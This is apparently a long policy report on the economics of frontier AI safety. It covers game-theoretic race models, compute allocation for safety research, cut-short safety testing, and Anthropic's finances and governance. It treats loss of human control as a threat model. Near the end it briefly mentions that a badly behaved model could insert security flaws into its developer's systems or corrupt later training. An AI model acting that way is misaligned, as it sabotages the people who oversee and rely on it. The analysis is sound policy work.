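Making the system cheaper and making it safer mostly require different people. An engineer who speeds up inference software can't become a good safety researcher in a few weeks, so moving that engineer would slow cost reduction without helping safety much. But both projects need the few people who know how the company trained the system. Both also need chips, and a large distillation run could take the machines that a safety team wanted for its experiments.

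Whether cutting costs helps or hurts safety depends largely on when the developer does it. Early savings that leave the system's behaviour largely unchanged, such as caching, can pay for more safety experiments. Distillation close to the launch is riskier, because it produces a different model that needs testing just as the company becomes able to sell it widely. A developer could spend heavily on cost reduction and still end the window with a well-tested product if it left enough time to test the version it planned to sell.

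### Gan's model of where safety compute should come from

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how a regulator should divide a developer's compute to minimize the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. At "full speed", the developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan asks whether additional compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

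The model starts with capability, *F*, which rises from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts. At full speed that takes 18 months. If *x* is the share of compute for capability research and *K* is the total stock, capability grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) · √(*xK*).

The factor *φ*(*F*) rises tenfold over the period because more capable models do research faster. Research speed scales with the square root of *x*, so halving *x* slows research to 71% of its previous pace. Since *K* doubles every six months, the slower developer finishes only 4.1 months late.

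Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*. With *s* as the share of compute for safety, knowledge grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *σ* · [½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)],

where *σ* is the amount learned each month at the usual 5% share. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

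Knowledge then reduces the danger. The risk at any moment is

*λ* = (*h* + *k* · d*F*/d*t*) · e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the risk of having a model of a given ability around for another month, and *k* is the risk of each further step in ability. Slowing down prolongs the first risk but gives knowledge more time to accumulate. Adding up *λ* over the whole period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is 75% at full speed.

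Gan's regulator also has to limit the harm to customers. In the main case, they can lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If customers give up the same share of compute throughout, safety gets 14.8% of compute and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 58%. The probability falls further, to 51%, if the developer concentrates the extra safety work at the start. Safety then gets more than a third of all compute at first, and its share returns to 5% by the halfway point. Starting early helps because knowledge gained then protects against more of the later danger. Customers also lose less at that stage, because the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips.

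Whether the compute for extra safety work should come only from customers depends on how much compute they could use once capability research ends. At the constant allocation, taking a unit of compute from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than taking it from customers, because the delay leaves more time to learn. But the delay also makes customers wait for the finished system and for the chips that the research would have released. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of all compute, the wait is a large enough loss that the compute should come from them, but if they could use less, some should come from capability research as well.

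These percentages follow from scenario judgements and aren't estimates of real risk. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan sets *σ* so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%, which assumes that safety research works. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The benefit would shrink if safety work were much less productive. Below about a sixth of the assumed productivity, slowing capability research would reduce the danger less than taking compute from customers would.

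The model also describes what a regulator should want, which may differ greatly from what a company would do. Gan's developer has no aims of its own, and rivals appear only as a deadline, though Gan treats competing developers in a companion paper. The model doesn't treat cost reduction as a separate use of compute. The result about timing carries over best to the window. Safety work is most valuable early, and customers lose least from it when they are getting little from the system, so Gan's regulator would have good reason to want a lot of it then.

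### How developers divide their compute now

Anthropic is the only developer for which this report has a recent figure for the share of resources spent on safety. It estimated that safety research took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. IT之家 reports that the company considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a leading model, so 6% of the compute could mean more than 6% of the effort. The estimate covers only one week, which may be unusual.

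Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, but the 6% figure is more reliable to use because news reports disagree about what the 12% measures. IT之家 reads it as safety's share of the compute for research done by AI, which would suggest that a larger share of Claude's research goes to safety than of the company's research as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reads it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven work, which doesn't measure safety work.

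Gan calculates from the company's registration statement that paying customers received at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more in those six months covered research and model development, but also free users and the company's internal use, so not all of it was capability research. If the whole 73% were research, a 6% safety share would be a little over 4% of the company's total compute.

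Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use similar proportions in an invented example of a developer's disclosure: 64% for capability research, 19% for customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 4% for research with minimal effect on capability. They count any work that helps both safety and capability as capability research, because a developer could otherwise relabel capability projects as safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes making developers publish what they produce with their safety compute, which would avoid the need to classify projects this way.

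The division of compute can change quickly. Estimates that Gan collected put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. The interview *Dylan Patel* (2026) discusses a shift back from inference to training as AI gets closer to improving itself. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. At that rate, a fixed 6% share would give safety researchers four times as much compute each year, though capability researchers would also get four times as much.

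With Gan's other assumptions unchanged, extra safety compute should come from capability research once that research takes more than 64% of the total, regardless of what customers could use later. Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that its share is above 64%, although free users and internal use may account for enough of the 73% to bring the true figure below that. The company's stated priorities, however, favor protecting model development. In the digest of the Rao interview, the finance chief describes a minimum amount of compute for model development that Anthropic won't go below, even if that makes customers harder to serve.

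## Working out how close rivals change the choice

A developer with no competitors would lose only time by studying its system before making it cheaper. If a rival is close behind, the developer could also lose customers. A small game with invented numbers shows how large that loss has to be to change the developer's choice.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each have a human-level system that is too expensive to sell widely. Each can put its people and chips into making the system cheaper, or study it first. They compete for a prize of 100, the profit from eventually selling such systems to ordinary employers. If both make the same choice, each gets its normal share, *a*. If one cuts costs while the other studies, the one cutting costs reaches the market first and takes a further *g* from its rival. Each developer that cuts costs adds *d* to the probability of a disaster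 that leaves both companies with nothing.

If the rival studies, the developer gets *a* by studying too, and on average (1 − *d*)(*a* + *g*) by cheapening. Cheapening pays more when

(1 − *d*)(*a* + *g*) > *a*, or equivalently *d* < *g*/(*a* + *g*).

If the rival cheapens, the developer gets (1 − *d*)(*a* − *g*) by studying and (1 − 2*d*)*a* by cheapening. Comparing the two gives the same condition, so the developer doesn't need to guess what its rival will do.

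For two equals with *a* = 50 and *g* = 30, cheapening is the better choice if *d* is below 37.5%. A leader with a normal share of 70 and only 15 more to gain should cheapen only if *d* is below about 18%. For its follower, with a share of 30 and the same 15 at stake, the limit is 33%. If *d* were 25%, the leader would study and the follower would cheapen.

The table gives the average payoffs for two equals when *d* is 10%, with the first developer's payoff listed first.

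| | Second developer studies | Second developer cheapens |
|---|---|---|
| First developer studies | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| First developer cheapens | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

Each developer does better by making its system cheaper, whatever the other does, so both end up with 40 instead of the 50 they would each get if both worked on safety. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The limits of 18% and 37.5% are very high. Few companies would go ahead with a product they thought had even a 10% chance of destroying them. If an evenly matched developer puts *d* at 1%, it needs to gain only about half a percentage point of the prize for making the system cheaper to be worthwhile. In this game, a lead makes a developer more cautious only if it already believes the danger is large.

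The game leaves out a lot. It counts only the companies' losses, although a disaster would hurt many other people. Each developer chooses only once, so neither can respond to the other. Each must also choose between cheapening and studying, when a company can do some of both. And the value of *g* assumes that customers stay with whoever reaches them first. If they switched easily and *g* were only 5, the limit for equals would fall from 37.5% to 9%.

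### Why companies race, and what helps them stop

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an influential model of an AI race. In the model, several teams try to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and decides once how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team whose skill minus care is highest finishes first. The less care the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

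*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the 2016 model to explain how a race to the bottom starts. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, which lowers the other companies' positions in the race and gives them a reason to cut theirs too. This can continue until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner.

They list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate, which means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else. It helps if the companies trust each other, if they all gain a lot from cooperating, and if they all lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only one to cooperate and gains little by being the only one to cheat. In the two-developer game, a small *g* meets the last two conditions, and a large *d* makes the shared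 loss bigger. Trust makes no difference in that game, because each developer does better by cheapening its system whether or not the other does the same. Trust would matter if each developer preferred to study when it expected the other to study too.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also give reasons to doubt that being first is worth so much. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies want to reach the market quickly, but regulation and liability limit how far they cut safety. Askell and colleagues don't believe that companies care only about profit, but they mostly assume it to examine a bad case.

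### Cheaper computing and more competitors

The running cost of a system could itself affect how much safety work rivals do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. With *X*ₚ as the computing for performance and *X*ₛ as the computing for safety,

performance ∝ *X*ₚ^*β* and safety ∝ *X*ₛ^*α* / performance^*θ*.

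Safety here means the probability that a developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster harms everyone.

When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more likely if it is above, because multiplying both amounts of computing by *c* multiplies safety by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). If *α* and *β* are both ½, ten times as much computing multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 1.8 when *θ* is ½, and by 0.56 when *θ* is 1½. Nobody has measured *θ* for a human-level system, so we don't know which case applies.

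Jensen and colleagues also consider the case where only one developer's computing gets cheaper. A modest advantage can make a disaster more likely. A very large one leaves the rival hardly able to compete, so the favoured developer can win while being safe. A developer that greatly lowers the cost of using its own system for research might get a similar advantage, but the early savings might just intensify the race.

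The number of rivals also matters, though economists have reached different results. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts more of it to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a certain number of competitors, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

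Polborn, one of the three, had earlier found almost the reverse for additional rivals. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. In both papers, a second developer creates a problem that a single one wouldn't have, but the papers differ on the effect of a third or fourth.

### When companies can watch each other

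In most of the models so far, companies choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a complete stop) to a maximum of 1. Safety research and preparation advance at a fixed speed *v* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety work can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

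A company's profit grows at rate *m* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *n* with its rival's. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *v*)(*m* − *n*). Fudenberg and Koh compare this difference with the effective hazard, a single number for the danger of racing.

| Effective hazard | What the two companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *v*)(*m* − *n*) | Racing, with no lasting agreement to keep a safe pace |
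| Between that and (1 − *v*)*m* | Either racing or keeping a safe pace |
| Above (1 − *v*)*m* | Keeping a safe pace, while racing in all circumstances is no longer stable |

In one of their examples, *v* is ½, *m* is 2 and *n* is 1, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both kept a safe pace. But if the rival is certain to race, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start. Trust matters in this case because each company races only because it expects the other to, and a credible promise could move both to the better result.

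Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain. If a company can race unseen for a time *L*, it builds a lead of *L*(1 − *v*) before its rival can react. When the danger is moderate, a safe pace lasts only if *L* is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information could have the opposite effect, with teams taking more risks when they knew how capable their rivals were. The difference depends on whether a company can respond later to what it learns. If it decides only once, learning that the race is close gives it a reason to take less care. If it can see a rival speed up and respond, the rival gains less by speeding up.

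### Gan's estimate of how much racing speeds things up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to Gan's earlier model of research, safety knowledge and danger. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research, while 5% still goes to safety and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the future value of all three.

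If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a basic value, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Finishing early improves the odds. If developer *i* takes *T*ᵢ months to reach AI that outperforms top experts, its chance of winning the prize is

*p*ᵢ = e^(−*κT*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−*κT*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the developers. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals would win 55% of the time instead of one time in three. The prize rewards speed, but it doesn't all go automatically to whoever finishes first.

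Gan then works out how much danger a month's delay has to remove before a developer will accept it. Let *V* be the fall in the total hazard from waiting one more month. A racing developer waits only if

*V* ≥ *Nδ* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

*N* is the number of developers, *δ* is the discount rate (the cost of getting the same money a month later), which Gan sets at 0.25%, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, which is one half. With three developers, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three, the industry should wait whenever *V* is at least 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower.

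The gap has two causes. First, each developer counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, because the other two bear the rest. That is why *δ* is multiplied by *N*. Second, the developers are competing for a prize, which produces the other term. A head start improves one developer's chance of winning by taking that chance from its rivals, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from it.

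| | Share of compute for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction that the unlimited common rule would achieve. The contest's share is smaller if Gan first makes each developer count the full danger of its own research while still competing for the prize. Research would then fall to 3.1% of compute and the probability to 33%, so the contest would account for only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that ignores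 two thirds of the danger gives every benefit of speed three times the weight.

With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest for customers accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the unshared danger matters more. Ending the contest would therefore help less if the danger were smaller.

One developer's restraint has a limited effect. If it cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the share under the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57%, achieving 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. A milder cut, to 10% of compute, leaves the rivals at 46% and the probability at 68%.

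Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, they find that if one company can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that rivals' response to a slight slowdown depends on the prize. With three developers, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the basic value and speed up if it is worth less. In his main case the prize is worth exactly three times the basic value, so a slight slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others, though a drastic one does.

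Racing also reduces the benefit of extra safety work. If all three developers had to use 25% of their compute for safety instead of 5%, they would put the other 75% into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also controlled the pace, it would fall to 4%.

As in the earlier model, the 18 months are an assumption, because Gan chose *κ* so that racing developers would take that long. The useful result is the comparison with 69 months, but it still depends on how productive safety research is. Gan also gives the developers no revenue from customers during the race, even though under the common rule they devote almost 95% of their compute to customers for nearly six years. Adding that revenue could make slowing down more attractive, or it could give developers more reason to rush to a better model.

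### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race online in pairs, with each person representing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned more in that round. Two Safe players got 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

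The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

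From the second round on, the 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The 56% is surprisingly high for a 90% maximum. In a nine-round game at that maximum, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would average under 7 each, because they would have a 90% chance of losing the 68 units they had earned.

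The data didn't support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and people's general willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In a model that also accounted for race position and the person's own last move, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the person would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4.

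The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

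A setback in this experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas the disasters in the models above hurt everyone. The players were paid volunteers with a few pounds at stake, and they had no board, lawyers or safety staff. Still, the copying is some evidence that one company's decision to cut corners could spread to its competitors.

### Safety tests that developers cut short

Testing is an obvious thing to cut when a rival is close, because it often comes just before a release. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) point out in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that tests can only establish a minimum for how dangerous a model is. A company that runs fewer or weaker tests is likely to underestimate the danger and take longer to notice that a model has crossed a limit. Bova and colleagues identify competition between developers as one cause of poor testing, though their evidence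 comes from simulations.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that some safety staff had felt pressured. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It sold GPT-4o at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. The company replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

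Both reports relied partly on people inside or close to the company. A shorter test also isn't necessarily worse, since a week of automated testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month of manual work in 2023. But some faults appear only after people have used a model for a long time, and automation is little help in finding them if nobody has thought to look.

Outside scrutiny has grown since then. METR now examines models that developers use internally, as it did at Anthropic in October 2026. Six companies also agreed to outside audits in a voluntary White House accord that September. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. A developer could therefore accept an audit and still give its testers very little time before a launch.

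### How long the leader's lead is

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months. That gap is a rough guide to the lead over China, because Chinese developers have released many of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI had estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

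The leader's American rivals are closer. If the best open-weight model is four months behind on Epoch AI's index, any company whose models still beat it must be less than four months behind. These comparisons cover only released models, so a developer could have a much longer lead in private, or a rival could already have caught up.

A lead of four months is short compared with the window. Suppose the leader moves some people and chips to safety and, as in the earlier example, breaks even after 22 months instead of 16. A rival that gets an equally expensive system four months later and cuts costs tenfold a year would break even about 20 months after the leader got its system. The leader would then reach ordinary employers more than two months after its rival. With a seven-month lead, the two would reach them at about the same time.

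To stay level with a rival four months behind, the leader could cut costs a little over sixfold a year instead of tenfold. Or it could stop cutting costs for four months and then resume at full speed. The follower may start with a cheaper system, since it can use newer chips and whatever methods other companies have published in the meantime. In that case the leader has less time to spare.

### Racing to build and racing to cheapen

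All of these models are about building more capable AI, but the main incentive also applies to cutting costs. A developer that cuts costs first takes customers from its rivals but bears only part of any harm. Secrecy is also a problem here, and may be a worse one, because a developer can hide lower running costs by keeping its list price unchanged. If costs fell tenfold a year, six months of hidden work would make the system about three times cheaper to run. A rival that had agreed to hold back might find out only when the price dropped.

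Making the same system cheaper, though, mostly avoids the risk that Gan attaches to each further step in ability, unless the developer distils the system into a new model. The risk of having the system around should still grow as more people run more copies. But in both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, danger depends on how capable the systems are, not on how many copies are running, so both omit the most direct risk of making a system cheaper.

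The prize is probably different too. A company that expects to build superintelligence may think that finishing first is worth almost everything, whereas a company that reaches break-even first gets a few months of extra sales and keeps the customers afterwards only if switching is difficult. That suggests a smaller *g*. But the money also arrives sooner and is easier to predict, so a board may find it harder to give up.

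Developers have less reason to hurry when progress is shared. Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. Cost reduction is already partly shared, since newer chips and published methods give no large developer much of a lead. Companies have more to gain from racing on work they keep private, such as distilling their own best system. The comparison with Gan's result is limited, though, because shared savings still bring the system into wide use sooner.

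Most of the models also treat time or computing spent on safety as a direct loss of speed. This assumption is too pessimistic early in the window, when the developer loses few sales by studying the system. But near break-even, the developer may have a newly distilled version to test, and if the nearest rival is four months behind, three months of testing would use up most of the lead.

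## Judging the pressure from investors and revenue

A developer that spends three months testing its system still has to pay its bills during that time. Developers reserve chips and data centres years in advance, and they have to pay for most of that capacity whether or not they have a new model to sell. While the best system is too expensive to sell widely, the developer has to cover those bills with revenue from something else.

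Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because it published a prospectus before listing on Nasdaq in November 2026.

### Fixed bills and uncertain revenue

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). The payments run over about two decades. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the amount due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 at $69.8 billion, and nearly half of the total is due before the end of 2030. Payments from late 2027 to 2030 would therefore average well over $100 billion a year. About $213.8 billion of the total is less firm, because Anthropic can end those contracts or they start only if certain conditions hold.

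Revenue is much less certain. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut their usage or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). As of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, roughly 15% of the compute and other payments Anthropic owes in the year from October. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that agree to a minimum spend over several years.

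The company earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month, while its payments due over the next year average $5.8 billion a month. It has to keep growing to cover both those payments and its staff, and it tells investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $4.2 billion a month.

### What a month without the best model costs

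A hypothetical developer spends $70 billion a year on compute, or about $5.8 billion a month. Its best model is cheap enough to sell widely, but the company is holding it back for more tests.

| Each month of delay | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales the new model would have made | 2.0 |
| Part of that which customers spend on older models instead | −0.8 |
| Extra sales from using the same chips for older models | −0.2 |
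| Net loss | 1.0 |

The $5.8 billion isn't in the table because the company owes it either way. Four months of delay cost $4 billion, not $23 billion.

The fixed bill determines how long the company can afford to wait. A developer with $20 billion in the bank and no other product would run out of money in under four months. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That would cover the next year's $69.8 billion bill about twice without any revenue, though the company has other costs.

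Customers who leave for a rival could nearly double the loss. If the developer earns $5.7 billion a month from its older models, and 5% of that revenue moves to a competitor during the delay and stays there for a year, it loses another $3.4 billion.

Early in the window, a system that costs 20 times the human wage might sell only $50 million a month, so four months of testing would cost at most $200 million. But in the earlier example, moving people and chips to safety work delayed break-even by six months, which would cost $6 billion at $1 billion a month.

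Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Cheaper inference would also free some chips, so the company could rent fewer at the higher price. If a safety team suddenly needs more chips, the company has to pay that price or take chips from another project.

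A developer can save only a limited amount by serving its current customers more cheaply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Halving the cost of serving customers would have saved $1.2 billion, or about 7% of revenue. A developer would gain more from lower costs by selling to people who can't yet afford the best system.

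### What the prospectus tells investors about safety

Anthropic states on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anyone who bought the shares had notice that the board might accept lower profits.

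Anthropic has already lost business over limits on how customers may use its models. It refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the dispute among the main risks to the business, because other customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue on principle, but refusing certain uses of a finished model is a different decision from spending months studying a new one.

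In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the first public version of Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. By his account, Anthropic would host outside evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow its research only if the whole industry did. The company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. A month later, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for others to do the same. The prospectus gave little sign of that decision, perhaps because a company selling shares has little reason to advertise delays it may never make.

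### What directors may do, and who can remove them

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. They can hold back a profitable model for safety reasons, or they can consider the danger, decide that the revenue matters more and release it. They cannot completely disregard either the shareholders or the public purpose.

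Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives directors a lot of room to strike that balance. Its law protects their decision if they are informed, have no personal conflict of interest and choose something a person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so being endangered by the company's AI is not enough. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

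Directors of an ordinary company have a lot of freedom too, and could defend months of testing as good for long-term profits. The legal difference is clearer when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Gadinis thinks the directors had to accept the bid, whatever their opinion of Musk, because it was so far above what they estimated the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered who the new owner would be.

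Control also depends on the shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five kinds.

| Share | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
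| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| Class N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. The founders use their share to choose who fills the other seats on the board. Public shareholders therefore can't vote out directors for either delaying or rushing a model.

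Outside investors could decide the result if most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' share then votes in the same proportions as the public's. That share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Mowshowitz also finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a global health charity, and Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a good general board than a group chosen for AI safety.

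Investors still have influence without votes. Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its cash, so unless revenue grows fast enough it will have to raise money again, and a low share price would make that expensive. The company also pays its staff partly in shares, so its best engineers could leave for a rival if the price fell for a long time. The founders each own about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which weakens their personal incentive to keep the share price high but still leaves each of them with about $4 billion.

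OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a non-profit foundation. In October 2025 it reached an agreement on its structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Delaware's attorney general announced that, on questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors would have to consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' returns. On paper, that is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. But both companies' safeguards can be changed. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, an interviewee in Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if the company asked to change the agreement. The same article reports that, before Anthropic's offering, a large enough majority of its investors could end the Trust.

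### Why waiting can make financial sense

Revenue from older models can pay for a good deal of caution. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. If customers are waiting for capacity, a pause in training may even raise revenue for a while, because the company can use the idle chips to serve them. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best way to sell AI. On that view, a company could slow capability research for purely commercial reasons. Safety researchers would have more time, but the company might use all the chips and engineers to serve customers and cut costs.

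A serious accident could cost a developer far more than a delay. If three months of testing cost $3 billion, the testing would pay for itself by lowering the chance of a $100 billion loss by three percentage points. If the accident could destroy a company worth $1.75 trillion, the valuation that the Associated Press reported after Anthropic's first day of trading, lowering its chance by less than a fifth of a percentage point would be enough. A very valuable developer therefore has a strong financial reason to test, as long as its directors believe that the danger is real and that testing helps.

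The incentive to prevent a disaster gets weaker, relative to the harm, when the disaster costs more than the company is worth. If the damage came to $10 trillion, shareholders could lose their $1.75 trillion, but other people would bear the rest. Lawsuits also take years, whereas revenue lost to a delay would appear in the next quarter's accounts. Even then, the victims may struggle to prove which system or decision caused the harm.

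Insurers would normally encourage safety by charging a careless company more or refusing to cover it. According to Nolan's account of the risk factors, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Its shareholders therefore carry more of the risk, which should make them care more about safety, but no insurer prices the danger in advance.

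Some failures would hurt the developer first. The prospectus warns that a badly behaved model could put security flaws into the company's systems or spoil the training of later models, much as Patel feared. During the window, when the developer is the system's main user, this risk gives it reason to study the system carefully, even without pressure from courts or customers.

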